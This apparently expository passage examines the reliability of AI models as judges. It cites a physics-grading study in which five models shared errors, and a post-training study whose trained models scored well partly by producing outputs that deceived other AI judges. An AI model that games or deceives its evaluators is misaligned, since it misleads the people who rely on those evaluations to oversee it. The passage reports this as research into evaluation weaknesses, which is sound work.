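AI judges can also reject an answer because it differs from the one they were given. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had five AI models mark physics answers that a person had also marked. On nine questions, all five gave zero to an answer that the person had given full marks. Some of these questions had no single right value, and in others the answer differed only by rounding. When the researchers supplied a false reference solution, all five models gave zero to correct answers on five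 longer questions because the answers did not match it. An AI reviewer that treats a field's accepted theory as the reference solution could likewise reject a correct paper that contradicts the theory.

Adding more AI reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. If five models each wrongly gave a score of zero to one in ten good answers, independently of one another, all five would fail only one good answer in 100,000. Nine unanimous failures mean that the models shared their errors. Shared weaknesses can also lead reviewers to accept work they should reject. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of AI judges that reason step by step before deciding. The trained models scored well partly by producing outputs that deceived other AI judges, including ones not used in their training.
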